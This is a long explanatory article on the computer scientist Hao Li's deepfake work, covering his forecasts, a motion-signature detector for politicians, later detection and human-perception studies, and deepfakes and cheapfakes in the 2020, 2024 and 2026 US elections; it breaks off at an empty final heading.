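# Hao Li on deepfake misuse in elections, fraud and disinformation

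## Making and detecting fake faces: Hao Li's work up to mid-2019

Hao Li is a German computer scientist who studies how to record a human face with a camera, rebuild it on a screen and make it move. In the late 2010s journalists began asking him about deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or sound recording that someone has made or altered with machine learning so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The word comes from a Reddit user called "deepfakes", who began putting celebrities' faces into sexual videos in 2017, as the computer scientist Shruti Agarwal (2021) recounts in *Detecting Synthetic Faces by Understanding Real Faces*. In June 2019 the US House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes. By then Li was making some of the most convincing fake faces of the time, and he had just helped to build a detector for them.

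### Digital faces for film and for sale

During his doctorate at ETH Zurich, Li and his colleagues developed a system that used a depth camera to animate a digital face live, without markers on the actor's skin. Apple later bought the company that grew out of this work, and a version of the technique reached the public in 2017 as Animoji, the animated cartoon faces on the iPhone X. Li moved to the film effects company Industrial Light & Magic and then, in 2013, to the University of Southern California (USC). His laboratory there scanned actors inside a sphere of lights and cameras that captured a face down to its pores, so effects teams could later change a finished scene or add the actor to a new one.

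Reporters mentioned Li's work on *Furious 7* (2015) more than any of his other jobs. The film's star, Paul Walker, died in a car accident halfway through shooting, and nobody had scanned him. The effects team used Li's face tracking to help put Walker's face on his two brothers' bodies in more than 200 scenes, according to *The world's top deepfake artist is wrestling with the monster he created*, Will Knight's August 2019 profile of Li in MIT Technology Review. Li described his part more narrowly in the news feature *Deep dive into deepfakes* (2021), saying that he had tracked a brother's face in 3D and transferred the expressions to the digital Walker, with no "advanced AI" and no deepfake. As in later deepfakes, one person's performance drove another person's face, but the film needed a studio's money and staff.

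Li told MEL Magazine in 2019 that he had wanted to make animating a person "faster, cheaper and more scalable", and that the idea of deepfakes took him "a bit by surprise". He said he started discussing faked politicians only when the media approached him.

In 2015 he also founded Pinscreen, a Los Angeles company that builds a three-dimensional avatar of a person from one photograph. In an interview with Joshua New (2019), *5 Q's for Hao Li, Associate Professor of Computer Science at USC*, he listed virtual meetings, online fitting rooms, games and AI-driven assistants as the uses he had in mind. He said deepfakes were mostly a side project to make people aware of the problem.

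Sam Gregory, director of the video and human rights nonprofit Witness, was less comfortable with the work. He told Knight that Li and others were "basically trying to make one-image, mobile, and real-time deepfakes". Gregory has a point, because the low cost and easy scaling that Li wanted for avatars would help a forger just as much. Pinscreen's later business also came closer to deepfakes than Li's list suggests. According to the World Economic Forum's biography, *Hao Li*, the company has done face replacement, de-ageing and lip synchronisation for film and television, including the series *Fallout*. Li is now a professor and dean at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi.

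### How face swaps and puppeteering work

A face swap starts from a video of one person, the performer. For each frame, a neural network generates the target's face with the performer's expression and head angle, and other software blends it into the picture. The body and movements remain the performer's. In puppeteering, software follows an actor's expressions, eyes and head, and a network shows the target making the same movements. Li demonstrated a live version in June 2019 in the PBS NewsHour report *Why deepfake videos are becoming more difficult to detect*, where the reporter Miles O'Brien appeared as Donald Trump, Shinzo Abe and Justin Bieber. Li acknowledged in the report that people could use the tool for "something really bad", but said its main purpose was entertainment. A lip-sync deepfake keeps a real video of the target and alters only the mouth to fit a new soundtrack.

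Many of these programs rely on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that dates from 2014. It consists of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which receives both real and generated images and estimates which are which. After each round, the training procedure adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told O'Brien that this process repeats a few billion times in quick succession. No human has to point out what looks wrong in a fake, because the training procedure uses the discriminator's estimates to correct the generator.

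Early face-swap software needed many pictures because its users trained a new model for each face. The model could reproduce a profile view or a half-closed eye only by learning it from images of that person. Li put the usual number of pictures at about a thousand, which made celebrities easy targets. Pinscreen's system, paGAN (for "photo-real avatar GAN"), avoids most of this work. Its developers train it in advance on many people, so it learns what faces have in common, such as how cheeks and eyes change in a smile. It then needs only one photograph of a new person to learn what is particular to that face.

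A single photograph still produced only a floating head on a black background. To show Barack Obama in a full scene, Li's group had to modify paGAN and train it on images of him. The face-swapping installation that Pinscreen took to Davos in January 2020 needed no training on the visitor, but it used tens of thousands of frames of each celebrity, as Li explained in fxguide's *Real-time "deepfakes"*.

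### A detector for five politicians

Early in 2019 Matt Turek, who managed a media forensics programme at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, asked Li to show his fakes to the programme's researchers. This led Li to collaborate with Farid, who was about to move to the University of California, Berkeley. Li made fakes for Farid to catch, then refined them to escape detection. That June the two groups presented a detector, which Agarwal, Farid, Li and three colleagues (2019) describe in *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*.

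Many detectors at the time searched for faults in the pixels, which a forger could erase by compressing or resizing the video. Agarwal and colleagues instead looked at how a person moves while talking. Agarwal had watched hours of Obama's weekly addresses and noticed that every time he said "Hi, everybody", he moved his head up to one side and then pursed his lips. She gave a second example in a Berkeley press release, which Neuroscience News republished as *Researchers use facial quirks to unmask 'deepfakes'*. If Trump's face is put on the comedian Alec Baldwin, she said, the expressions are still Baldwin's.

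To turn such habits into numbers, the team used OpenFace2, a free program that measures small muscle movements in each frame, such as a raised brow, a wrinkled nose or a dropped jaw. They took 16 of these and added four measurements: the up-and-down angle of the head, its sideways tilt, the width of the mouth and the gap between the lips. They then calculated how closely each pair of measurements rose and fell together over a ten-second clip. Twenty measurements make 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs, and the resulting 190 correlations form the speaker's motion signature.

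The correlation is the standard Pearson coefficient. For two measurements *x* and *y* it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the clip. It is 1 when the two rise and fall in strict proportion, near 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls as the other rises. Li's own illustration, in his interview with New, was a person who nods when starting to speak. Suppose, then, that a politician lifts the head as the mouth opens, and that an impersonator speaks the same words. The numbers here are invented, and five moments stand in for the 300 frames of a real clip.

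| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between lips, both speakers (mm) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Head angle, politician (degrees) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Head angle, impersonator (degrees) | 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

For the politician, the top of the fraction is 14 and the bottom is √(10 × 20), about 14.1, so r is 0.99. The impersonator's head passes through the same five angles at different moments, so the top of the fraction falls to −4 and r to −0.28. A viewer might notice nothing, since both speakers open their mouths equally wide and move their heads equally far. But a face swap or puppeteered video built on the impersonator shows the politician's face with the impersonator's correlation. The pairing of head angle and lip gap was among the five most useful for Obama, all of which involved the mouth.

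The classifier, a one-class support vector machine, learns only from genuine footage. It draws a boundary around the region where a person's real clips lie in the space of 190 correlations. A new clip scores positive inside the boundary and negative outside it, and the distance from the boundary indicates confidence. The team didn't train it on fakes because a representative collection would go out of date as the methods changed. They also didn't train it to separate Obama from random strangers, because such a classifier would have accepted nearly all the lip-sync fakes, in which most of the face is Obama's.

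The team built separate models of Obama, Trump, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren from YouTube videos of their speeches, addresses and interviews. Usable footage ranged from 2.2 hours for Warren to 12.5 hours for Obama. Li's group supplied fakes for testing the models, including face swaps that put the politicians' faces on their comic impersonators, made with roughly 5,000 training images per politician.

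*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* reports its results mainly as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine clip scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The last column of the table for Obama gives the share of his genuine clips that the model accepts when the threshold lets through only 1% of the false ones, a measure closer to daily use.

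| Obama against | AUC, 10-second clips | AUC, whole segments | Genuine 10-second clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 0.95 | 0.98 | 62% |
| Comic impersonators | 0.94 | 0.99 | 56% |
| Face swaps | 0.95 | 0.99 | 61% |
| Lip-sync fakes | 0.83 | 0.93 | 30% |
| Puppeteered fakes | 0.97 | 1.00 | 40% |

For the other four politicians, the average AUC on short clips was between 0.92 and 0.98. The Berkeley release said the models were right "between 92 and 96 percent of the time", but those numbers look like AUC values, which do not measure the share of correct verdicts. For example, a threshold strict enough to catch 99% of face swaps of Trump would also have rejected 69% of his genuine ten-second clips. Longer footage helped a great deal. On whole segments, a threshold that caught the same share of face swaps accepted 96% of Obama's genuine material.

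Heavier compression barely changed the method's scores. A leading pixel-based detector, which the team ran without retraining, did no better than guessing on the lip-sync fakes. Using only the 29 most useful correlations raised the lip-sync AUC on short clips from 0.83 to 0.95, though the team had picked those 29 partly by testing them on a sample of the same fakes.

Some of the test material was thin, with less than three minutes of face swaps of Warren, and lip-sync and puppeteered fakes only of Obama. The AUC fell to its lowest, 0.61, in interviews where Obama looked at the interviewer instead of the camera, or paused and looked down while he thought. Retraining with such interviews raised it only to 0.82. In her later thesis, Agarwal added that each new person requires a new model, which takes considerable effort, and that the 20 hand-picked measurements would probably not separate a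 large number of people. The detector therefore suited a handful of much-filmed leaders giving formal speeches, and could not help a private person whose face was put into a sexual video.

### "Only for a short while"

The same month, Li told The Verge, in *Deepfake detection algorithms will never be enough* (2019), that any deepfake detector, including his own, would work only for a short while. In 2018, for example, researchers had found that people in face swaps blinked too rarely, because the training pictures seldom showed closed eyes. Soon after they published, the next generation of software produced normal blinking. The motion signature was harder to defeat, because a forger would have to reproduce the way the target's face and head moved together, but Li told New a few months later that this might become possible.

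Later work supports the warning but qualifies it. *Detecting Deepfake Talking Heads from Facial Biometric Anomalies* (Norman and Farid, 2025) tested a detector that needs no model of the individual. It classified 96.6% of videos correctly when the face swaps came from the program used in its training, but only 48.3%, no better than chance, on an outside collection. Retraining on that collection raised the figure to 99.1%. A detector can therefore fail abruptly on unfamiliar fakes and recover once its makers retrain it on examples, though this doesn't help the first people who encounter those fakes. Researchers are also still working on person-specific detection. *MOTIF* (2026) measures what each part of a 3D face description contributes to it.

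Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes on a large platform. Delip Rao of the AI Foundation considered a 97% accurate detector checking the roughly 350 million images that Facebook then received each day. It would misjudge more than ten million of them. Li still wanted platforms to label, at a minimum, any video that automated systems flagged as manipulated. But he expected fakes to become undetectable eventually, saying "Videos are just pixels, ultimately", and such labels only work while detectors can still identify fakes.

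## Autumn 2019: a shortened forecast and a doubt about the threat

Until September 2019 Li had said only that fakes would become undetectable eventually. On 18 September, at EmTech, an MIT Technology Review conference, he said that he and Farid were working on an approach that assumed perfect deepfakes, which he expected "in two to three years". There would then be "no way to tell if it's real or not". Two days later, on the business channel CNBC, he said that ordinary people would be able to make "perfectly real" fakes in six to twelve months.

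When CNBC emailed Li to ask about the change, he replied, according to Business Insider, that recent developments, including a Chinese app called Zao, had led him to "recalibrate". On 2 October he repeated the shorter forecast in WBUR's *Perfect Deepfake Tech Could Arrive Sooner Than Expected*. Later that month he told New that he wouldn't be surprised if people could consistently make completely convincing deepfakes "in a year or two". In January 2020 he said in the BBC's *Deepfakes* that "we are already at the point where you can't tell the difference".

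Zao appeared in China's iOS App Store on 30 August 2019. Two days later it was the store's most-downloaded free app, Digital Trends reported. A user supplied one photograph, and within seconds Zao put that face on an actor in a clip from a film or a series such as *Game of Thrones*. Li said at EmTech that only a few months earlier he had thought it might be years before the general public could do this easily.

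Zao can't fully explain the shorter forecast, because Li had already discussed the app at EmTech, where he gave the longer one. The forecasts may differ because he was answering different questions. At EmTech he was talking about fakes that no method could detect, and on CNBC about realistic fakes that anyone could make. But he didn't keep to this distinction. He also told CNBC that there would soon be "no way" to detect deepfakes, and he told WBUR that even the best possible algorithm would fail.

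Press reports added to the confusion by running separate claims together. Futurism described, in a single sentence, technology that was easy to use, perfect and virtually impossible to detect with the naked eye. Threatpost wrote that Li expected "completely undetectable" videos in as little as six months. These claims need to be checked separately, because forensic tests can detect a fake that fools viewers, and a laboratory can make a convincing fake years before the public can.

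### Fooling the naked eye

On CNBC, Li said that most deepfakes were still very easy to spot by eye, though some were "really, really convincing". Four months later he told the BBC that people could no longer spot them, but there was little evidence for this. The BBC's reporter tried Li's live face-swapping installation at Davos and found it "more comical than sinister". An unreleased clip of a world leader giving a speech, which Li had made and chosen to show, did persuade the reporter. It was evidence of what a leading laboratory could do, but not of what people were likely to see online.

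Giorgio Patrini, director of the Dutch deepfake-tracking company Deeptrace, gave the BBC a reason to doubt the threat. He said that a convincing fake of a stranger was relatively easy to make, but that millions of people know a famous politician's voice and expressions.

Fake still images of faces became hard to spot early. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reviews nine studies of such images, and in many of them untrained people did little better than chance on the high-quality fakes. People did better with videos. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) showed 195 young adults short clips of public figures, with sound, half of them deepfakes from sites such as YouTube. The participants recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real clips. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 people judged whether a speaker was the named person, and were right about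 73% of the fakes.

Newer programs generate the whole scene, including the speaker and the room, from a written description or a single picture. Li had predicted in his interview with New that software would generate "entire scenes surrounding the head". In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested how well people recognise such videos. They took 271 real clips of one person speaking and used seven recent generators to make 2,420 fake counterparts. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, then judged five-second silent clips from this collection and from two collections of more conventional deepfakes.

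The volunteers recognised 52.6% of the new fakes, which the paper calls barely above chance. That understates their performance, because they called only 24% of the real clips fake. Someone who saw no difference would call real and fake clips "fake" equally often, so the gap between the two rates is the better measure. The table gives that gap, calculated from the paper's figures.

| Clips | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | Gap (percentage points) |
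|---|---|---|---|
| Celeb-DF++ (face swaps and talking faces) | 74.5% | 24.5% | 50.0 |
| DeepSpeak v2 (deepfakes of paid actors) | 69.8% | 27.2% | 42.6 |
| DF26, all seven generators | 52.6% | 24.0% | 28.6 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 starting from a real first frame | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.2 |

On average, people could still see something wrong in the new fakes, but much less than in face swaps. With one generator, LTX 2.3, they could see almost nothing wrong. The figures also weaken Patrini's argument a little. People recognised about 70% of silent fakes of unknown actors, and Chen and Goh's participants managed only 72% with famous speakers and sound. The comparison is rough because the studies used different fakes, but the kind of generator seems to matter more than whether the viewer knows the face.

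Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, found much the same with 87 people and silent clips of scenery, history and film. Participants recognised 43% of the clips that Google's Veo 3 had made from text, and wrongly called 36% of the real clips AI-generated, a gap of only seven points. Siwei Lyu (2025), who runs a media forensics laboratory at the University at Buffalo, judged in *2026 will be the year you get fooled by a deepfake* that fakes now reliably fool non-experts in everyday settings, above all in low-resolution video calls and on social media. This is expert opinion, but the experiments support it. By June 2026, Farid had similarly concluded that the average internet user can no longer reliably tell real from artificial, according to a summary on Ground News (2026).

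Li was right about where deepfakes were heading, but his forecast was too early. The twelve months he gave CNBC ended in September 2020, and the evidence that ordinary viewers fail to spot deepfakes comes from about five years later.

### Defeating the best detector

When Li made his forecasts, Facebook, Microsoft and several universities were sponsoring a contest for deepfake detectors. The winning model correctly classified 78% of 54 videos sampled from the contest, according to *Beyond AI advice* (2026). It made too many errors for use in a court or a newsroom, but it was far from the complete failure that Li had predicted.

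By February 2024 Li seemed to have changed his mind. He was working in Abu Dhabi, where colleagues at his university were developing detection tools, and he told Combs, in *Why the deepfake video detection race is heating up*, that it was becoming "more and more difficult to create an undetectable deepfake". This is close to the reverse of what he had said in 2019. Later reports have mostly contradicted this. In October 2026 the same newspaper, The National, reported the opposite view from police in the neighbouring emirate, in *Dubai Police says deepfakes getting harder to detect*.

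Shykula and colleagues tested nine published detectors, all trained on an older collection of manipulated faces. One had an AUC of 0.94 on Celeb-DF++ but 0.50, no better than guessing, on the new videos. The best of the nine reached only 0.70 there. The team retrained that detector on clips from a single generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 on three commercial generators not used in the training, including Veo 3.1. It stayed at about 0.70 on a fourth, Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from LTX 2.3 instead made the detector slightly worse on average.

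So software can find traces in the new videos, at least from some generators. But a detector's makers can't know beforehand which training examples will help with the next generator. Norman and Farid had found the same sudden failure and recovery with face swaps.

The results for LTX 2.3 are the best reason to treat Li's claims separately. When it started from a real first frame, human viewers could not identify the fakes, yet three of the detectors reached AUCs of 0.80 to 0.84 without retraining. In *FakeParts* (2025), which used many partly altered videos, the 80 human participants instead beat every automated method tested, averaging 75.3%.

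Farid still expects to find measurable traces even after a file is compressed or resized. In Scientific American's *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, he said the hardest part is keeping false alarms low, since people ignore a tool that keeps flagging real callers as fake, much as they ignore car alarms. He also expects to solve detection for live calls before recorded files, because a forger has to produce the fake instantly on a call but can work on a file all day.

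None of this supports Li's statement that the best possible algorithm would fail. A strict version of that statement is hard to refute, because a perfect fake should be possible in principle if videos are just pixels. But in 2026, forensic software can still detect many fakes that people can't.

### Easy for anyone to make

Li's forecast had already come true in a narrow sense when he made it, since anyone in China with a phone could use Zao. But Zao's makers chose the clips, so users could put their faces on Leonardo DiCaprio in a famous scene but could not make a politician say something new. Li pointed this out on WBUR, saying that with Zao disinformation "isn't really the biggest concern", and named privacy as the other problem.

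A writer for Lawfare later made a face swap for free in about ten minutes on a nearly three-year-old iPhone. The writer admitted that it had flaws but thought it at least as convincing as the ones on which the journalist Kevin Roose had spent $85.96 in cloud computing. Patrini had told the BBC that the most sophisticated tools were free but needed expertise, and that they would take years to become widely accessible. His forecast was closer to the truth than Li's. Only in December 2025 did Lyu say that the technical barrier had fallen "almost to zero", because a person could describe an idea, have a chatbot write the script and get a finished video with sound within minutes.

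Anyone can download LTX 2.3, the model that made the clips that fooled Shykula's volunteers. Each clip took about three minutes to make on one data-centre graphics processor. The team made fake official statements only with downloadable models, because the platform it used for the commercial generators restricted such statements.

### "I don't even think that deepfakes are the real threat"

Headlines about perfect fakes in six months gave only one side of Li's views that autumn. In the WBUR interview he said that nobody needs a deepfake to spread disinformation, and that he didn't think deepfakes were "the real threat". He saw some good in them, because demonstrations made people think about whether what they were watching was real. He told Threatpost that false pictures and stories were already out of control on social media and that deepfakes were more of the same.

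A reporter for MEL Magazine asked Li what would happen if a stranger took fake evidence of a crime to the police. Li answered that he was "quite optimistic". He said people would become "immune" to video and say that someone had perhaps manipulated it. He compared this to "the Photoshop effect", which he said "hasn't ruined our lives". He then began to say that there would be other consequences, but trailed off.

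The comparison is reasonable up to a point, since most adults know that a photograph may be retouched, and photographs remain useful. But suspicion protects people only if they doubt fakes more than real footage. Someone who doubts everything will reject more fakes, but also more genuine evidence. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford's Center for Internet and Society raised this problem in the same MEL article, saying that as fakes improve, jurors may begin to doubt even properly admitted evidence.

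The experiments give Li's prediction limited support. Sarfraz and colleagues report a general bias toward assuming that clips were AI-generated, but their own averages don't show one, since participants judged slightly less than half of the clips to be AI-generated and half were. Suspicion was strong only for scenery, where participants judged about 52% of the real footage to be AI-generated. Chen and Goh's participants were equally confident about real clips and deepfakes, although they made more mistakes with the deepfakes. Participants in such studies also know that they are looking for fakes. People are probably less wary in daily life, since they usually aren't looking for fakes when they scroll through their phones.

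On WBUR, Li called awareness only a first step, to be followed by the flagging he had already asked platforms to do. He was less relaxed by January, when he warned the BBC about elections.

### Judging what a video is for

If detectors were going to fail, platforms would need another way to decide what to flag. "The question is not really detecting the deepfake, it is detecting the intention," Li told Threatpost. He pointed out that much altered video is harmless entertainment or satire. On WBUR he imagined a data-driven system, mainly for social media, that could tell whether a video was meant to harm people. Such a test could also catch misleading videos made without machine learning, which fits his view that disinformation doesn't depend on deepfakes.

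One of Li's own fakes shows how hard this would be. He had put Trump's face on Alec Baldwin, who was impersonating Trump, and the BBC printed a picture from it next to the real Baldwin, with a caption that explained the trick. That use was satire, or at least a demonstration. If somebody posted the same clip without the caption the night before a vote, as a leaked recording of Trump, it would be a deception. Software that examines only the video would have to classify both uses the same way, because the pixels are identical. To separate them, it would need the caption, the account's history, the timing and some idea of what the audience will believe.

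Deepfakes of politicians were already circulating. In October 2019 the French AIDS charity Solidarité Sida posted a deepfake of Trump announcing that AIDS was over, with a message in which the charity called the clip the first fake news that could become real. Without that message, the clip would be a false medical announcement. A deepfake that gave the Argentine president Mauricio Macri the face of Adolf Hitler needed no such message, because nobody could mistake it for a genuine recording.

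It is also unclear whose intention should count. A comedian may make a clip as a joke, a campaign worker may repost it to deceive, and a voter may pass it on in good faith.

MEL Magazine quoted a more general objection from Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University who studies how platforms govern speech. She had said that the more platforms automate such decisions, the more likely they are to make errors or censor people. She added that the definitions of satire, fake news and fiction "are all huge philosophical questions". Her objection is strong because satire often works by looking like the real thing, so many of the errors would affect satirists. Reasonable people also disagree about whether a given clip is satire, whereas whether its pixels were altered is a question of fact.

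Klonick's objection is a stronger argument against automation than against Li's principle, which platforms already had in their written rules. Reddit told Threatpost that it banned misleading impersonation but made exceptions for satire and parody of public figures. Human moderators can apply a rule like that to reported posts, though they are slow and make mistakes.

Li still held to the idea in 2024, when he told Combs that the work was about where a video came from and "what was its intention". Origin is easier to determine than intention. Lyu, for instance, wants cameras and editing tools to cryptographically sign what they produce, which can help establish where a file came from. But an authentic file can still carry a false caption.

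In November 2026, TikTok launched a tool worldwide that avoids the question of intention. Asharq Al-Awsat's *TikTok Launches Tool to Help Public Figures Detect Deepfakes Globally* (2026) reports that politicians and accounts with many followers can use it to find and report AI-generated content that uses their image without consent. Likeness and consent are much easier to establish than a stranger's purpose. But a politician can also report an unflattering parody, and somebody then has to decide whether it is satire.

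## Faked candidates and disowned footage: the 2020 US election and after

In January 2020, Li told the BBC at the World Economic Forum in Davos that people were already using the existence of deepfakes to discredit real footage. When someone caught on video calls it a fake, he said, "it's very hard to prove otherwise". But he thought political disinformation was the greater threat to democracy. False news was already manipulating elections, he said, so "imagine what would happen if you added sophisticated deepfakes to the mix?" He warned that someone could subtly put words into a politician's mouth and nobody would know, or the correction would come too late. He expected worse in developing countries with limited digital literacy, where he said "you could even spread stuff that got people killed".

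In October he had said on WBUR that nobody needs a deepfake to spread disinformation. Both statements can be true, since a fake video might help a false story that already works spread further. But they lead to different predictions. Political liars will keep telling simple lies if those work well enough, but will switch to deepfakes as soon as they can if deepfakes spread lies further.

Patrini, the director of Deeptrace, replied to Li in the same article. He said politicians were hard to fake because their faces are familiar and the tools still required skill. A forger also has to imitate the politician's voice and choose words the politician would credibly say, "which limits what you can do". He expected detectors to keep improving, like anti-virus software. He agreed that indistinguishable deepfakes would eventually become commonplace and could be a serious political weapon, so the two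 men disagreed mainly about when this would happen.

Patrini's point about credible words applies well to a faked confession to a crime, but less well to the subtle change Li had in mind. A real speech with one altered sentence keeps the original setting and most of the speaker's mannerisms, and Li and Farid's detector did worst on lip-sync fakes of this kind. The comparison with anti-virus software is also less reassuring than Patrini meant it to be, because an election may be over before the update arrives.

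### Bazookas and slingshots in 2020

The law professor Danielle Citron warned in 2019 that deepfakes could undermine democracy "by tipping an election". In November 2020 WIRED published *What Happened to the Deepfake Threat to the Election?* (2020), which AllSides reposted in part. Patrini answered "Not really, no" when the magazine asked whether deepfakes had contributed to the campaign's upsets.

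There was plenty of misleading video. On 30 August the Republican congressman Steve Scalise shared a clip edited to distort Joe Biden's views on defunding the police. The same day Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, tweeted a video in which Biden seemed to fall asleep during a television interview. Hwang and Watts (2020), in *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*, classed both as cheapfakes, meaning misleading videos made with ordinary editing rather than machine learning. They added that people who share cheapfakes can pass them off as jokes.

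The Scalise clip came close to what Li had described at Davos. It featured Ady Barkan, a health care activist who has the neurological disease ALS and speaks with a computerised voice, which somebody had manipulated without needing a deepfake. Barkan noticed the change because he knew what he had said, and he wrote about it in the Washington Post within days. Scalise took the video down. Li's fear of late corrections was more justified. According to Gold, in *Tech's ever-growing deepfake problem*, platforms often labelled such videos only after hours or days. Facebook labelled a slowed-down clip that made the House Speaker, Nancy Pelosi, look drunk, but left it up because its policy was aimed mainly at deepfakes.

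In NPR's *Where Are The Deepfakes In This Presidential Election?*, Farid compared the deepfake to a bazooka and ordinary splicing to a slingshot, adding that "the slingshot works". NPR found one notable exception, a video of Biden sticking his tongue out, which Trump tweeted and Lindsay Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy classified as a deepfake.

Li had given the same explanation as Farid in October, but others were possible. Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed to the time needed to train a model, the availability of data and the need to avoid being traced. Turek, the DARPA official who had brought Li and Farid together, told NPR that nobody could yet download an app, type in a script and get a deepfake. Paul Barrett of New York University suggested to WIRED that the warnings had worked by persuading forgers that journalists would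 quickly expose them. If the obstacle was technical, deepfakes should have become common once the tools were easy to use.

Good deepfakes may also have circulated without anyone noticing. "How would anybody know?" asked an adviser to a Democratic candidate who had run an openly fake advertisement as a warning, speaking to WIRED. The magazine tested Reality Defender, a prototype from the AI Foundation that combined several laboratories' detectors. The tool rated a fake video of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un as unlikely to be manipulated and passed a fake video of Trump that Li had made. It flagged a video of a journalist with Elon Musk's face, but also flagged the unaltered original. Four clips are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the results showed that an editor could not have relied on the tool that autumn.

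Even so, an undetected fake of a presidential candidate seems unlikely to have mattered much in 2020. The candidate's staff know what the candidate said, usually have the original recording, and have every reason to complain. A candidate for a county office has much less help. David Doermann, who directed an AI institute at the University at Buffalo, told NPR that deepfakes could do substantial damage in local races.

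### The robocall and the other fakes of 2024

By 2024 a forger no longer needed much skill to copy a voice. That January an estimated tens of thousands of Democratic voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which an imitation of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The political consultant Steven Kramer had paid a magician named Paul Carpenter $150 to make the recording, according to The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes*. Carpenter used ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning service costing as little as $5 a month. He said the job took him 20 minutes and cost $1, PolitiFact reported.

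The call overcame one of Patrini's obstacles, imitating the voice, and avoided another because a phone call doesn't show a face. It is probably the clearest American case of what Li warned about. Yet PolitiFact noted that it stood out partly because nobody repeated it, even though almost anyone could have. AI also did not drive two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks before the vote, that immigrants were eating pets and that the federal disaster agency was mishandling hurricane relief.

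The most systematic look at that year is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. For every case in a WIRED collection of AI use in elections around the world, they recorded what the AI was for and estimated what similar content would have cost without it. Half of the uses weren't deceptive, and the rest would have been cheap to make without AI. A human impressionist could have read the Biden message, for example. They concluded that the demand for false stories deserves more attention than the supply. The security writer Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, saying that people share political material largely as a social signal.

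The collection includes only uses that somebody discovered, so it can't rule out a successful hidden fake. The cost argument is also incomplete, because forgers who could have made a fake cheaply by other means might not have bothered. Still, other researchers have also found less deception than the public imagines. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, report that deceptive deepfakes are only a fraction of the political ones online, even during elections.

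*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation from Kapoor and Narayanan's. It found that influencers and political consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because a hidden attack could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. Kramer's $6 million fine is the sort of penalty they would want to avoid. The difference matters for forecasting because simple alternatives to deepfakes will always exist, but views of what is respectable can change within one election cycle.

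The evidence is mixed on whether a deepfake deceives people better than the same lie in another form. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger (2021) found that political deepfakes were about as credible as other fake media. A fake sound recording did slightly better than a fake video, though the difference was not statistically significant. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues found in the same year that video had some advantage over text in changing beliefs. Neither result supports the implication of Li's "imagine what would happen" that adding video to a false story transforms its effect.

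### Campaigns make their own deepfakes in 2026

In the 2026 midterms, candidates and their allies made deepfakes openly, as paid advertising. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American political advertising, had identified 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, with about $20 million spent on them. It had identified 164 by early September, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and 220 by 11 October, when spending had reached $137 million. Its staff find the ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing, so they describe the totals as an undercount. Republican candidates or groups sponsored 80% of the ads on the September list, and 69% of all the ads on that list carried no AI disclaimer.

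These totals include much that would not usually be called a deepfake. Amos (2026) reports in *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* that many of the spots relied on humour and exaggeration. A candidate for mayor of Los Angeles appeared as Batman, and a candidate for governor of California fought as a gladiator.

Others did make opponents appear to say things they had not said. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) describes an ad from Ken Paxton's Senate campaign in Texas in which a fake James Talarico, the Democratic candidate, scribbles on a Bible with a crayon and recites a mock verse about six genders. In a Pennsylvania ad, a fake Governor Josh Shapiro says that the ad was made with AI, then claims to have fast-tracked data centres after receiving $5 million in contributions. A group in Michigan invented a scene of the Democrat Abdul El-Sayed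 playing a board game with a card that read "Death to America". The group disclosed its use of AI and defended the ad as "grounded in El-Sayed's own public statements".

Solender reports that four states prohibit some uses of deepfakes in political ads and 27 more require disclosure, but that no federal law covers them. A November 2025 study found that political actors were wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from the press and the public. By June, what campaigns considered acceptable had visibly changed. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy & Technology told PolitiFact that the Trump administration's regular use of AI images had been "a really normalizing force" since the study.

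Li was right that people would put words into politicians' mouths, but he feared subtle fakes that nobody would recognise. The Paxton and Shapiro ads were caricatures from a known opponent, and the victims could answer them at once. Some of the other ads are harder to classify. A series in Georgia showed Senator Jon Ossoff having beauty treatments, with no disclosure, and a viewer could reasonably have believed the footage was real while understanding that the ad was an attack.

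Javaid (2026) judged in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that the ads did not sway voters. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race, and the party that had paid for most of the ads lost badly. These results are weak evidence about any single ad, because Talarico might have won by more without the ads, but they count against the idea that deepfakes can easily decide an election. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

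### The liar's dividend

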